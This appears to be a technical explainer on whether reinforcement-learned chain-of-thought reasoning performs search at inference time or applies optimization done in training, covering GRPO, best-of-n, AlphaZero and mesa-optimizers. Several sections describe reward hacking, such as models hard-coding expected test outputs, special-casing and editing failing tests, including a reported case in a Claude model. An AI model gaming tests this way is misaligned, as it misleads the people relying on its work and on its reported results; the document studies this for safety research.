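# Whether chain-of-thought reasoning trained by reinforcement learning is search at inference time or optimization done in training

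## How outcome-based reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long deliberation before it answers. Developers make one through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program grades the attempts, and training adjusts the model's internal settings to make well-graded attempts more likely. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the grade depends only on the final result, such as whether the number is right or the code passes its tests. It is less clear what the finished model does when it deliberates. It may search, producing candidate solutions to the current problem and choosing among them. Or most of the searching may have happened during training, and the finished model applies habits that led to good grades on earlier problems. A model could also do some of each.

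### From predicting text to reasoning

Training starts from a base model, a neural network that has learned only to predict text, most of it written by people. The network reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network is a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that turns a situation into probabilities over what to do next. The policy $\pi_\theta$ gives the token $o_t$ the probability $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$, where $q$ is the question, $o_{<t}$ is the tokens already written, and $\theta$ is the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

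The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The company did not deliberately add machine-written text, though some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. Other developers do add such text deliberately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, lists synthetic data from other models among the training material. Calling a base model "a predictor of human text" is therefore slightly inaccurate, and more so than it was a few years ago, but it is still the right first description. Given a mathematics problem, a base model writes what might plausibly follow it on a web page, whether that is a good worked solution or a bad one.

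A worked solution is a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Lambert gives an example in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*. Asked for the sum of all primes below 20, a reasoning model lists the primes, adds them one at a time (2 and 3 make 5, and 5 more makes 10) until it reaches 77, and then states the answer. Each running total becomes part of the text from which the network predicts the next token, so the model does not have to produce 77 in one step. Users had found by 2022 that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers. Willison (2024) presents the later reasoning models as an extension of that trick in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

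Reinforcement learning extended chain-of-thought reasoning by training it according to its results. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 12 September 2024) introduced the model o1. It reported that o1, with one attempt at each problem, solved 74% of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Its predecessor GPT-4o solved 12%. The accuracy of o1 rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought and disclosed little about the algorithm.

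In January 2025, DeepSeek published a method that applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no human-written solutions to copy. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME during training. Its responses also grew much longer, although the reward had no term for length, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often when going back over its work. Because its text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, DeepSeek added several training stages for its main release, DeepSeek-R1. These included training on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and a later round of rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1-Zero is the cleaner test of outcome-based reinforcement learning because R1's training also included imitation.

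Current models also combine training methods and are trained on a much wider range of tasks. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) first on example responses and then with reinforcement learning on software engineering, search, terminal use, mathematics, chat and other tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card describes the company's reasoning models in nearly the same words as the o1 announcement.

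### One step of training

DeepSeek's algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced as a variant of an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), that needs fewer computing resources. PPO requires a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well a response is going. GRPO replaces that network with a comparison of several responses to the same problem.

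At each training step, the current policy generates a group of $G$ responses to a problem $q$. The responses differ because the program draws tokens at random. DeepSeek used 16 responses per problem for R1-Zero, as did NVIDIA for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A checker then scores each response. For mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming it runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning between the required tags, but no part of the reward depended on what the reasoning contained.

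Next comes the comparison. If the rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, response $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

which is its distance from the group average, measured in standard deviations. Last, the update changes the weights. In its simplest form it moves them in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

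where the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction of change in the weights that most increases the probability of one particular token at the place where it occurred. A positive advantage pushes that probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The original version also divides each response's inner sum by the length of the response.

If a model samples 8 responses to a programming problem and 2 pass the tests, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each passing response gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failing one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero. The training update then makes every token in the passing responses, including the reasoning before the program, slightly more probable in its context, and every token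 in the failing responses slightly less probable.

The size of the push depends on how rare success was:

| Responses that pass, out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | no signal | no signal |

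A lone success on a hard problem gets the strongest reinforcement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, attributes this to the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to problems whose responses nearly all pass or nearly all fail. If all eight responses pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the numerator is zero and the problem contributes nothing through its advantages (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the model already solves between 20% and 80% of the time. This form of training works only if the model sometimes produces a correct response itself.

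The full objective also limits how far the model changes, in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved too far from its value when the response was sampled. A separate term penalizes distance from a reference model. For R1-Zero, this penalty had a small coefficient of 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without keeping it close to the base model.

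A single training step changes the model only a little. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 responses per problem, or about 5.3 million graded responses in total.

### What the reward cannot tell apart

Every token in a response shares one advantage. Suppose one of the two passing responses goes down a wrong path for a page, notices the mistake, starts again and gets the program right. The wrong path receives the same +1.73 as the correction. A failing response may contain nine sound steps and one mistake, and all ten receive −0.58. These errors in assigning credit average out only over many responses. Updates to phrases that appear equally often in passing and failing responses roughly cancel, while a habit that raises the pass rate, such as rechecking an intermediate result, is strengthened over thousands of problems without anyone having to identify it. A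 habit that merely tends to accompany success will be strengthened in the same way.

Shao and colleagues also tried process supervision, a finer form of grading in which a trained model scores each step of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues decided against using neural networks to grade either steps or final answers on R1-Zero's reasoning tasks, because they had seen such graders exploited in large training runs, which is harder to do with a rule that checks the final answer.

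A program can still pass its tests without solving the problem. In the example of 8 responses, one of the two passing programs might solve the general problem, while the other contains a list of the test inputs and returns the expected output for each. Both receive +1.73 because the formula doesn't depend on how a program passed. If the problem is so hard that only the program with the list passes, that program receives +2.65 and the seven genuine attempts all become less probable. This can happen only where the model can see or guess the tests, as it often can when it works inside a code repository. Hidden tests make it much harder to pass this way, but the algorithm treats any program that does so the same way.

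Special-casing means writing code that returns the expected outputs for the known tests instead of solving the general problem. Anthropic used the term in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reporting that the model occasionally did this in coding work after several failed attempts at a general solution. It traced the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. That card uses the term both for programs that output expected values directly and for solutions that are not general enough, but Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in a passage quoted by Taucher (2025), calls the first kind hard-coding and only the second special-casing.

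Reward hacking means scoring well on the training reward by doing something its designers did not intend. Skalse, Howe and colleagues define it formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* using two reward functions, a true one that expresses what the designers want and a proxy that training optimizes. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if no change in policy that raises the expected proxy reward can lower the expected true reward. A finite test suite is a hackable proxy for correct software, because a policy can shift from writing general programs that sometimes fail a test to writing lists of expected answers that always pass, which raises its test score while making its programs worse.

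Specification gaming is a broader term than reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over instead. This is also reward hacking, because the arm exploited its training reward. But specification gaming can also occur after training, when no reward is being computed. For example, a released model might edit a failing test so that its code appears to work, which meets the stated goal by unintended means.

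### When the checker is gone

When a developer releases a model, its weights normally stop changing, so a user's question changes only the text the network reads. The checker is usually absent too, since people mostly ask questions whose answers they don't already have. However, a coding agent can often run a project's tests, and an operator can build a selection procedure around the model, as OpenAI did with o1 on the AIME. Taking the most common answer among 64 responses raised the score from 74% to 83%, and using a trained scorer to rank 1,000 responses raised it to 93%. The ranking procedure is clearly a search, because a program outside the model generates candidates, evaluates them and keeps the best.

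The 74% figure comes from single responses, with no outside scorer and no second attempt, yet those responses contain long deliberation. Willison noted that OpenAI advised developers to allow around 25,000 tokens of hidden reasoning for suitable prompts. In a chain of thought that long, the model may try one approach, find a fault in it, and switch to another. *o1 a technical primer* describes one interpretation, in which o1 uses no explicit search algorithm but reinforcement learning has made it better at implicit search within the chain of thought. The rival interpretation is that the appearance of search is a product of training. In this view, words such as "wait", and the rechecking that follows them, became common because they accompanied passing answers, and the released model now writes them whether or not the rechecking affects its answer. The two interpretations differ on whether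 evaluations within the chain of thought determine which answer the model gives.

Much of the interest in this question comes from AI safety. One reason to regard a language model as relatively safe is that it imitates people, and so tends to work in ways they would recognise. That reason may not carry over to a model trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning, which selects for results. Guo and colleagues deliberately left out the imitation stage for R1-Zero, arguing that copying human reasoning limits a model to the level of its examples and closes off "non-human-like reasoning pathways". The timing of the selection also matters. If nearly all of it happens in training, a released model's unintended strategies should mostly be ones that earned reward there, and its developer could hope to find them by examining the training tasks. A model that searches effectively while in use could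 find a new unintended strategy for a test that was not part of its training.

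## What separates search at inference time from optimization done in training

Inference-time search means producing several candidates for a problem while the model is in use, evaluating them, and using the evaluation to choose which one to keep. Trained optimization means that the selection happened during training and its result is stored in the weights, so the model applies the result without repeating the selection. The two differ in how a system arrives at its answer. Either can produce a correct proof or a working program, so the quality of the answer does not reveal which one was used.

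### Direct and amortized optimization

The two categories follow a distinction that Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* (2022), took from Bayesian statistics. A direct optimizer computes the best answer to each new problem as it arises. An amortized optimizer applies a function, learned beforehand, that maps problems to solutions. The term "amortized" comes from accounting, because learning the function takes a lot of computation that is then spread over every later use. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives a case in which a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

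Millidge's formulas are for estimating some unknown $y$ from data $x$. (He writes $\theta$ for the unknown, a letter that here stands for a network's weights.) The direct version is

$$y^*_{\text{direct}} = \arg\min_{y}\ \text{KL}\big[\,q(y;x)\ \|\ p(x,y)\,\big]$$

where $p(x,y)$ is a probability model of the data and the unknown together, $q(y;x)$ is the current estimate, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. In words: take this one data point and adjust the estimate until it fits the model as closely as possible. The amortized version, with its left-hand label tidied, is

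$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*)\sim D}\big[\,L(y^*, f_\phi(x))\,\big]$$

where $D$ is a dataset of problems paired with good solutions $y^*$, $f_\phi$ is a network with adjustable weights $\phi$, and $L$ is the penalty when the network's output differs from the good solution. After training, a new problem costs one calculation of $f_{\phi^*}(x)$.

The idea does not depend on Bayesian statistics. A commenter on the post suggested writing the direct case as $g(x) = \arg\min_{y \in A} L(y)$, where the system searches a set $A$ of available actions for the one with the lowest loss, and $A$ can grow with the computing budget. A direct optimizer minimizes loss over answers, once per problem, during use, whereas an amortized optimizer minimizes it over weights, during training, for all problems together.

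The amortized formula needs a dataset of good solutions, and DeepSeek had none when it trained R1-Zero. *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022) describes the alternative, in which training scores the model's own outputs by the objective itself and needs no known solutions. Outcome-based reinforcement learning works this way. It looks for the weights that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\big[\,r(q,o)\,\big]$$

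the average reward $r$ of the policy's own responses $o$ over the training questions $q$. Millidge counts such methods as amortized, because they use the reward only as a source of updates to a policy.

Amos distinguishes fully amortized models, which never use the objective after training, from semi-amortized models, which do, usually in repeated steps. A semi-amortized model might, for example, start from a learned first guess and improve it. A coding model that can run a project's tests as it works is semi-amortized if it uses the results to improve its program.

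### More computation and unfamiliar problems

Millidge argues that, given unlimited computation, a direct optimizer would find the optimal solution, while an amortized optimizer would converge on the best statistical summary of the solutions in its training data, which may not include the optimal one. His example is a language model asked for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI. A model that was better at predicting text from 2022 would better imitate people speculating about that textbook, but would come no closer to solving alignment.

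Millidge expects a similar difference on unfamiliar problems. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing time, and with more time its play can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before. A network trained to name good moves needs millions of games, and its play in a strange position depends on how well it generalizes from them. He concludes that amortized systems, such as this network, are probably safer, since their behaviour should stay near what they learned and developers can shape it through the data as well as the reward.

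Some commenters thought he was describing current networks and datasets more than amortization itself. One pointed out that computation can also be used to produce training data. A reinforcement learning agent with a huge amount of compute would try nearly everything, including the unwanted solutions a direct optimizer would have found, and would then learn the ones that were rewarded. This objection is strong for outcome-based reinforcement learning, where the training data are the model's own graded attempts. Knowing that a model stays close to its training offers little reassurance if the training already rewarded an unintended strategy. The argument about unfamiliar problems is stronger, because once training stops, a fully amortized policy can only generalize from what it has learned.

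Language models fit the scheme awkwardly. Millidge, writing nearly two years before o1, thought that a single forward pass (one run of the network) leaves little room for search because it has a fixed length and cannot loop. A commenter replied that nobody really knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs. But a model runs many forward passes when it writes text, and Millidge suggested that an optimizer could form across them, with the text as its memory. He thought this would be hard in ordinary text prediction and more natural where a model has a scratchpad for intermediate work. In a footnote, he described chain-of-thought prompting as eliciting "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability".

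### An optimizer by internal structure

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had earlier proposed a stricter definition. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function, and represents that function explicitly. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching and the cap itself runs no optimization algorithm.

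A training algorithm is an optimizer under this definition because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer. Its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose among options, which can differ from the base objective used in training. In their toy example, training rewards an agent for reaching the door in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to look for doors or for red things, and the difference shows only when it meets a blue door.

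They also give a reason why training might produce a searching network. They measure optimization in bits, one for each halving of the space of possible policies. Suppose training can spend $P$ bits on an environment with $N$ kinds of problem, each of which needs its own policy. Giving the network the ability to do $x$ bits of search during use costs $f(x)$ bits, and the remainder has to cover all $N$ kinds of problem. The optimization applied to each one is

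$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P = 1{,}000$, each bit of search takes 20 bits to build, and finite computing time limits $x$ to 30. With 10 kinds of problem, a network that never searches gets 100 bits per problem, and one that searches as much as it can gets 70. With 100 kinds, the figures are 10 and 34. These numbers are invented, and Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy, but it is plausible that the more varied the problems are, the less training can prepare for each and the more useful a general ability to search becomes. They add that memory favours search because it lets a system store intermediate results. A chain of thought provides that kind of memory.

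The definition excludes some systems that hit their targets very reliably, such as the heat-seeking missiles Abram Demski discusses in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A missile follows a single path and corrects it as its sensors pick up the target, without comparing alternatives. Demski calls this control, and uses selection for processes that can try many options and compare them. A chess program does both, since it picks each move by comparing possible continuations but cannot take back a move in the real game. Inference-time search is selection. A reasoning model that corrects one line of work as errors turn up might be closer to control.

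### Five questions

An explicitly represented objective is hard to find in a large neural network, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged. The following questions are easier to answer and keep most of what matters in their definition and Millidge's.

1. Does the system produce several candidates for the problem at hand?
2. What evaluates them?
3. Does the evaluation decide which candidate the system keeps?
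4. Where did the standard of evaluation come from?
5. Does more computation during use improve the result by that standard?

A search, as the term is used here, requires candidates, an evaluation of them and a choice that depends on the evaluation. A program that writes ten drafts, scores them all and always submits the first one is not searching, because the scores don't affect its choice. A mesa-objective differs from an objective that people specified in where the standard used for evaluation came from.

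The question of whether a system does better with more computation comes from Millidge's argument about unlimited computing. The answer is only evidence about whether the system is searching. Long multiplication takes more steps for longer numbers, so a system with more time can multiply larger ones, even though it compares no options. A search that has already examined every option also gains nothing from extra time.

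### Best-of-n, tree search and a chess network

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of $n$ responses and is search in every respect. OpenAI used it with o1, ranking 1,000 responses per problem. Whoever wrote the tests or trained the scorer sets the standard. Drawing more responses can raise the best score found but never lower it, though a higher score does not guarantee a better answer. If one response in a thousand exploits a gap in the tests, a batch of a thousand has about a 63% chance of containing at least one such response.

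Monte Carlo tree search does something similar, with sequences of moves as the candidates. It repeats four steps, which *Minibal* (2026) lists as selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation. The program follows promising moves through the tree of positions it has already considered, adds a new position, plays on from there with random moves to get a result, and uses that result to update its estimate of every move on the path. After many rounds it plays the move that has done best. In this basic version, the standard is the rules of the game, which determine who won each simulated game. More rounds generally make the estimates more reliable. Millidge uses tree search as his classic example of direct optimization.

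A network that plays from a single forward pass relies on optimization done in training, not on search at inference time. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate positions from 10 million human games by searching, then trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on the results. One version learned to predict Stockfish's preferred move. It reads the position, computes once, and plays the move with the highest probability. These probabilities are the network's policy. They can look like scores for candidate moves, but the network does not first produce a move and then assess it. The selection happened earlier, when Stockfish searched and when training fitted the weights to Stockfish's results. Extra time would not help the network, because its calculation has a fixed length.

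Ruoss and colleagues' main model is harder to classify. Given a position and one legal move, it predicts the winning chances that Stockfish would give that move. It does this for every legal move, about 30 in an average position, and plays the one with the highest prediction. Ruoss and colleagues say it uses no explicit search, meaning that it does not explore sequences of future moves. Still, it evaluates several candidates and chooses among them based on those evaluations, so it performs a search one move deep. It cannot use more time either, since it has nothing left to examine after the last legal move.

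Its results illustrate why performance alone cannot show whether a system is searching. The largest version solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and AlphaZero with tree search solved 95.6%. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a network that learned to play chess well without a built-in tree search would plausibly have to develop something like one internally. That may have happened here, since successive layers could carry out some look-ahead. In smaller test models, accuracy was much higher with 8 layers than with 4 and levelled off at around 16. The experiment does establish that a network can store a good approximation of the results of Stockfish's search without exploring a tree of its own.

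### How AlphaZero combines the two

DeepMind's AlphaZero uses search to train a policy and the policy to guide its search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes a position $s$ and returns move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and an expected result $v$. The tree search uses $v$ in place of random play to judge a new position, and $\mathbf{p}$ to decide which moves deserve attention. In AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that AlphaZero generalized, each simulation follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

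$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. $Q$ is the average evaluation found so far beneath that move, $P$ is the probability the network gave it, and $N$ counts how many simulations have tried it. $U$ is a bonus for exploration that shrinks with every visit. A move with probability 0.6 and nine visits gets one-fifth of the bonus of an untried move with probability 0.3. When the simulations end, the visit counts determine a new set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.

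These are usually much better than the network's own. Training therefore moves the network towards them by minimizing

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the actual result of the game. The first term pulls the predicted result towards the real one, the next pulls $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the last keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides a stronger search, whose output becomes the next target. In Millidge's terms, a direct optimizer produces the solutions and training amortizes them. The cycle has a condition, which *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states: search improves the policy as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. If the network overrates a certain kind of position, a longer search may just find better ways of reaching it.

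The same network can play with its search switched off, so researchers have measured what each part contributes. AlphaGo Zero's network alone had an Elo rating, the usual scale of playing strength, of 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. With search it reached 5,185, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. In a separate chess tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, with its own scale, search again made a large difference:

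| Program | Policy network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method | 2,292 | 2,858 |

Without search, Leela's network came within 200 rating points of AlphaZero with search, so a better-trained policy can make up for much of the missing search. But adding search still raised Leela's rating by 566 points. A good policy also reduces the amount of search needed. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, and did not lose any of the 100 games they played.

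### When selection happens and where its standard comes from

AlphaZero selects moves during play, using a value function it learned in training. The timing of selection is therefore a separate question from where the standard for selection came from.

| | People wrote the standard | Training produced the standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection during training** | Reinforcement learning with a rule that checks final answers | Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human judgements |
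| **Selection during use** | Best-of-n with a test suite; tree search that plays simulated games to the end | Best-of-n with a trained scorer; AlphaZero's tree search |

One system can appear in several cells. While AlphaZero trains, the rules of the game determine who won, and that result shapes the value function that later guides its search. A commenter on Millidge's post gave an example in which the row changes but the standard stays the same. A developer with a reward model can optimize once in training, producing a policy that needs only one attempt per question, or can leave the policy alone and optimize during use, filtering many attempts at every question with the reward model.

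A mesa-optimizer would also judge candidates during use by a standard that training produced, but nobody would have designed its search. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes similar two-level arrangements outside computing, in which a slow but reliable outer test, such as bankruptcy or death, trains a faster inner one that may be misguided. If a reasoning model searches within its chain of thought, it may be in the same position. A checker graded its answers in training, but during use it would have to judge candidates by whatever standard it learned. Evidence that training heavily optimized a model is therefore not evidence against search during use.

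### Adapting to history without searching

Some behaviour looks like search because a system changes what it does in response to events. Researchers at DeepMind trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, on bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, that pay out at different and unknown rates. The rates were reset for each episode. With its weights frozen after training, the network still tried the arms at the start of an episode and then settled on the best one. Some readers took this as evidence that training had created an optimizer inside the network.

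The objection is that elementary reinforcement learning theory predicts the behaviour whatever the network computes internally. If an agent cannot see the payout rates, the best policy must depend on the rewards received so far, and successful training finds a policy close to the best one. Even a simple rule adapts in this way: an agent that stays with an arm after a reward and switches after a failure will spend more time on the better arms without ever comparing them.

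Defenders of the optimizer reading can reply that the trained networks do better than such a rule. Their internal activity seems to track the statistics that an ideal Bayesian learner would keep. This adaptation is more sophisticated, but it still counts as amortized inference because a stored rule could turn those statistics into a choice. Tasks where planning and habit lead to different choices provide stronger evidence. Similar networks have learned to navigate mazes, and an experiment designed to distinguish look-ahead planning from simpler learning favoured planning. But a network trained on many problems of one design might still have stored the choices that planning would produce, much as Ruoss and colleagues' network stored what Stockfish's search had found.

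Calling all such adaptation search would make the term useless, because any capable agent adjusts to what it observes. A reasoning model does this at every token, since each token depends on all the text before it. A model that writes a wrong step and then corrects it has responded to its earlier text, but it is harder to tell whether it also weighed alternatives and kept the better one. To find out, researchers have to examine the network's internals, or alter the evaluation the model has written and see whether its answer changes.

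## When training and sampling lead to the same answers

Best-of-n sampling selects answers while a model is in use, and reinforcement learning selects them in training. On a task with a pass/fail check, each possible answer can have exactly the same probability under both methods, so nobody could tell from the answers which method produced them. This equality holds for an idealized kind of training, which real training only approximates, and it no longer holds if the checker is removed.

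### The best policy under a penalty

The idealized version rewards good responses and charges the policy for moving away from the base model. For a question $q$, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}\big[r(q,o)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid q)\ \|\ \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid q)\big]$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The solution is

$$\pi^*(o \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(o \mid q)\,\exp\!\big(r(q,o)/\beta\big)}{Z(q)}$$

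where $Z(q)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A small $\beta$ makes the factor large.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation of the formula. Shifting a little probability onto response $o$ changes the objective at the rate $r(q,o) - \beta\big(\log\frac{\pi(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(o \mid q)} + 1\big)$. At the best policy, this rate must be the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability from a response with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the objective. Setting the rates equal and solving for $\pi$ gives the formula.

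With a pass/fail reward, $r$ is 1 or 0, so all passing responses get one common factor, $e^{1/\beta}/Z$, and all failing ones get another, $1/Z$. If the base model passes with probability $p$, the best policy passes with probability

$$\mu = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, turns this around to find the $\beta$ that produces a desired pass rate:

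$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

To reach a 90% pass rate, $\beta$ has to be about 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it passes half the time.

### Best-of-n with a pass/fail check

Best-of-n draws $n$ responses from the base model and returns a random one of those that pass, or a random failing one if none do. All $n$ fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the pass rate is $1-(1-p)^n$. A pass/fail check does not rank the passing responses, so the chance that a particular one comes back depends only on how often the base model writes it. Best-of-n therefore also multiplies every passing response by one common factor and every failing response by another. Two distributions built this way from the same base model are identical if their pass rates are equal. Putting best-of-n's pass rate into Dymetman's formula gives the matching penalty:

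$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \log\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p\,(1-p)^{n-1}}$$

If the base model passes the tests for a programming problem 10% of the time and $n = 16$, the pass rate becomes $1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81.5\%$. The matching value of $1/\beta$ is about 3.68, so $\beta$ is about 0.27. Under either method, each passing program is 8.1 times as likely as it was under the base model, and each failing one is about a fifth as likely.

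The match depends on the base pass rate, however, and a training run normally uses one $\beta$ for all its problems.

| Base pass rate | $\beta$ that matches best-of-16 | Pass rate with best-of-16 | Pass rate after training with $\beta = 0.272$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35 | 15% | 29% |
| 10% | 0.27 | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 0.09 | over 99.9% | 97.5% |

Compared with best-of-16, training with a single $\beta$ helps more on hard problems and less on easy ones.

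A developer can also divide the work between the two. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, studied training that rewards a policy for pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. They proved that the best policy has the same exponential form, except that $\beta$ gives way to

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{k(1-\mu)^{k-1}}$$

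where $\mu$ is the trained policy's pass rate on a single attempt. The penalty is stronger on problems the policy already solves reliably. For the 10% problem, with $\beta = 0.272$ and $k = 16$, their equations give a single-attempt pass rate of only about 24%. But 16 attempts by that policy would succeed almost 99% of the time. Training stops early there because selection during use can do the rest.

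Best-of-n and the exponential formula match exactly when scores are pass/fail. When scores have many levels, the two are only similar, because best-of-n depends on the order of the scores while the exponential formula depends on their size. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier proofs that the two are asymptotically equivalent, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the gap per token that remains as responses grow long.

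### Special-casing keeps its share

Now suppose that 8% of programs are real solutions and 2% are special-cased ones, which together make up the 10% that pass. Both methods multiply each share by 8.147, so real solutions rise to about 65.2% of all answers and special-cased ones to about 16.3%. Special-cased programs still make up a fifth of all passes.

Stronger selection does not change that fraction. As $n$ grows without limit, or $\beta$ shrinks to zero, both methods approach what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the base model restricted to responses that pass. Here, 80% of its responses would be real solutions and 20% would be special-cased ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) expresses the success rate of best-of-n as the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer times the share of accepted answers that are correct. More attempts can improve only the first factor. In the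 example, the product is $0.815 \times 0.8 \approx 0.652$.

Special-casing's share of passes can stay constant on each problem and still rise overall. This happens if we add a harder problem that the base model never solves properly but games 1% of the time. With one attempt at each problem, special-casing accounts for 3 in every 11 passes, or 27%. Best-of-16 raises this to 32%, and training with $\beta = 0.272$ raises it to 41%, because training increases the pass rate on the harder problem more than best-of-16 does. With unlimited selection the share reaches 60%, because the harder problem then always yields a gamed answer.

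Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that repeated attempts cannot reduce the probability that a checker accepts a wrong answer, which limits accuracy however much computing is used. On two programming benchmarks with limited tests, they found that a model's false-positive rate was strongly correlated with its accuracy on a single attempt, and that extra attempts could not make a weak model as accurate as a sufficiently strong one. When they penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

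### Over-optimization under both methods

With a pass/fail check, more selection on a single problem never lowers the share of real solutions among all answers. Selecting by a graded score from a trained reward model is riskier. The highest-scoring of a handful of responses is probably one of the better ones, but as the number of responses grows into the thousands, the top scorer is increasingly likely to be one that the reward model badly overrates.

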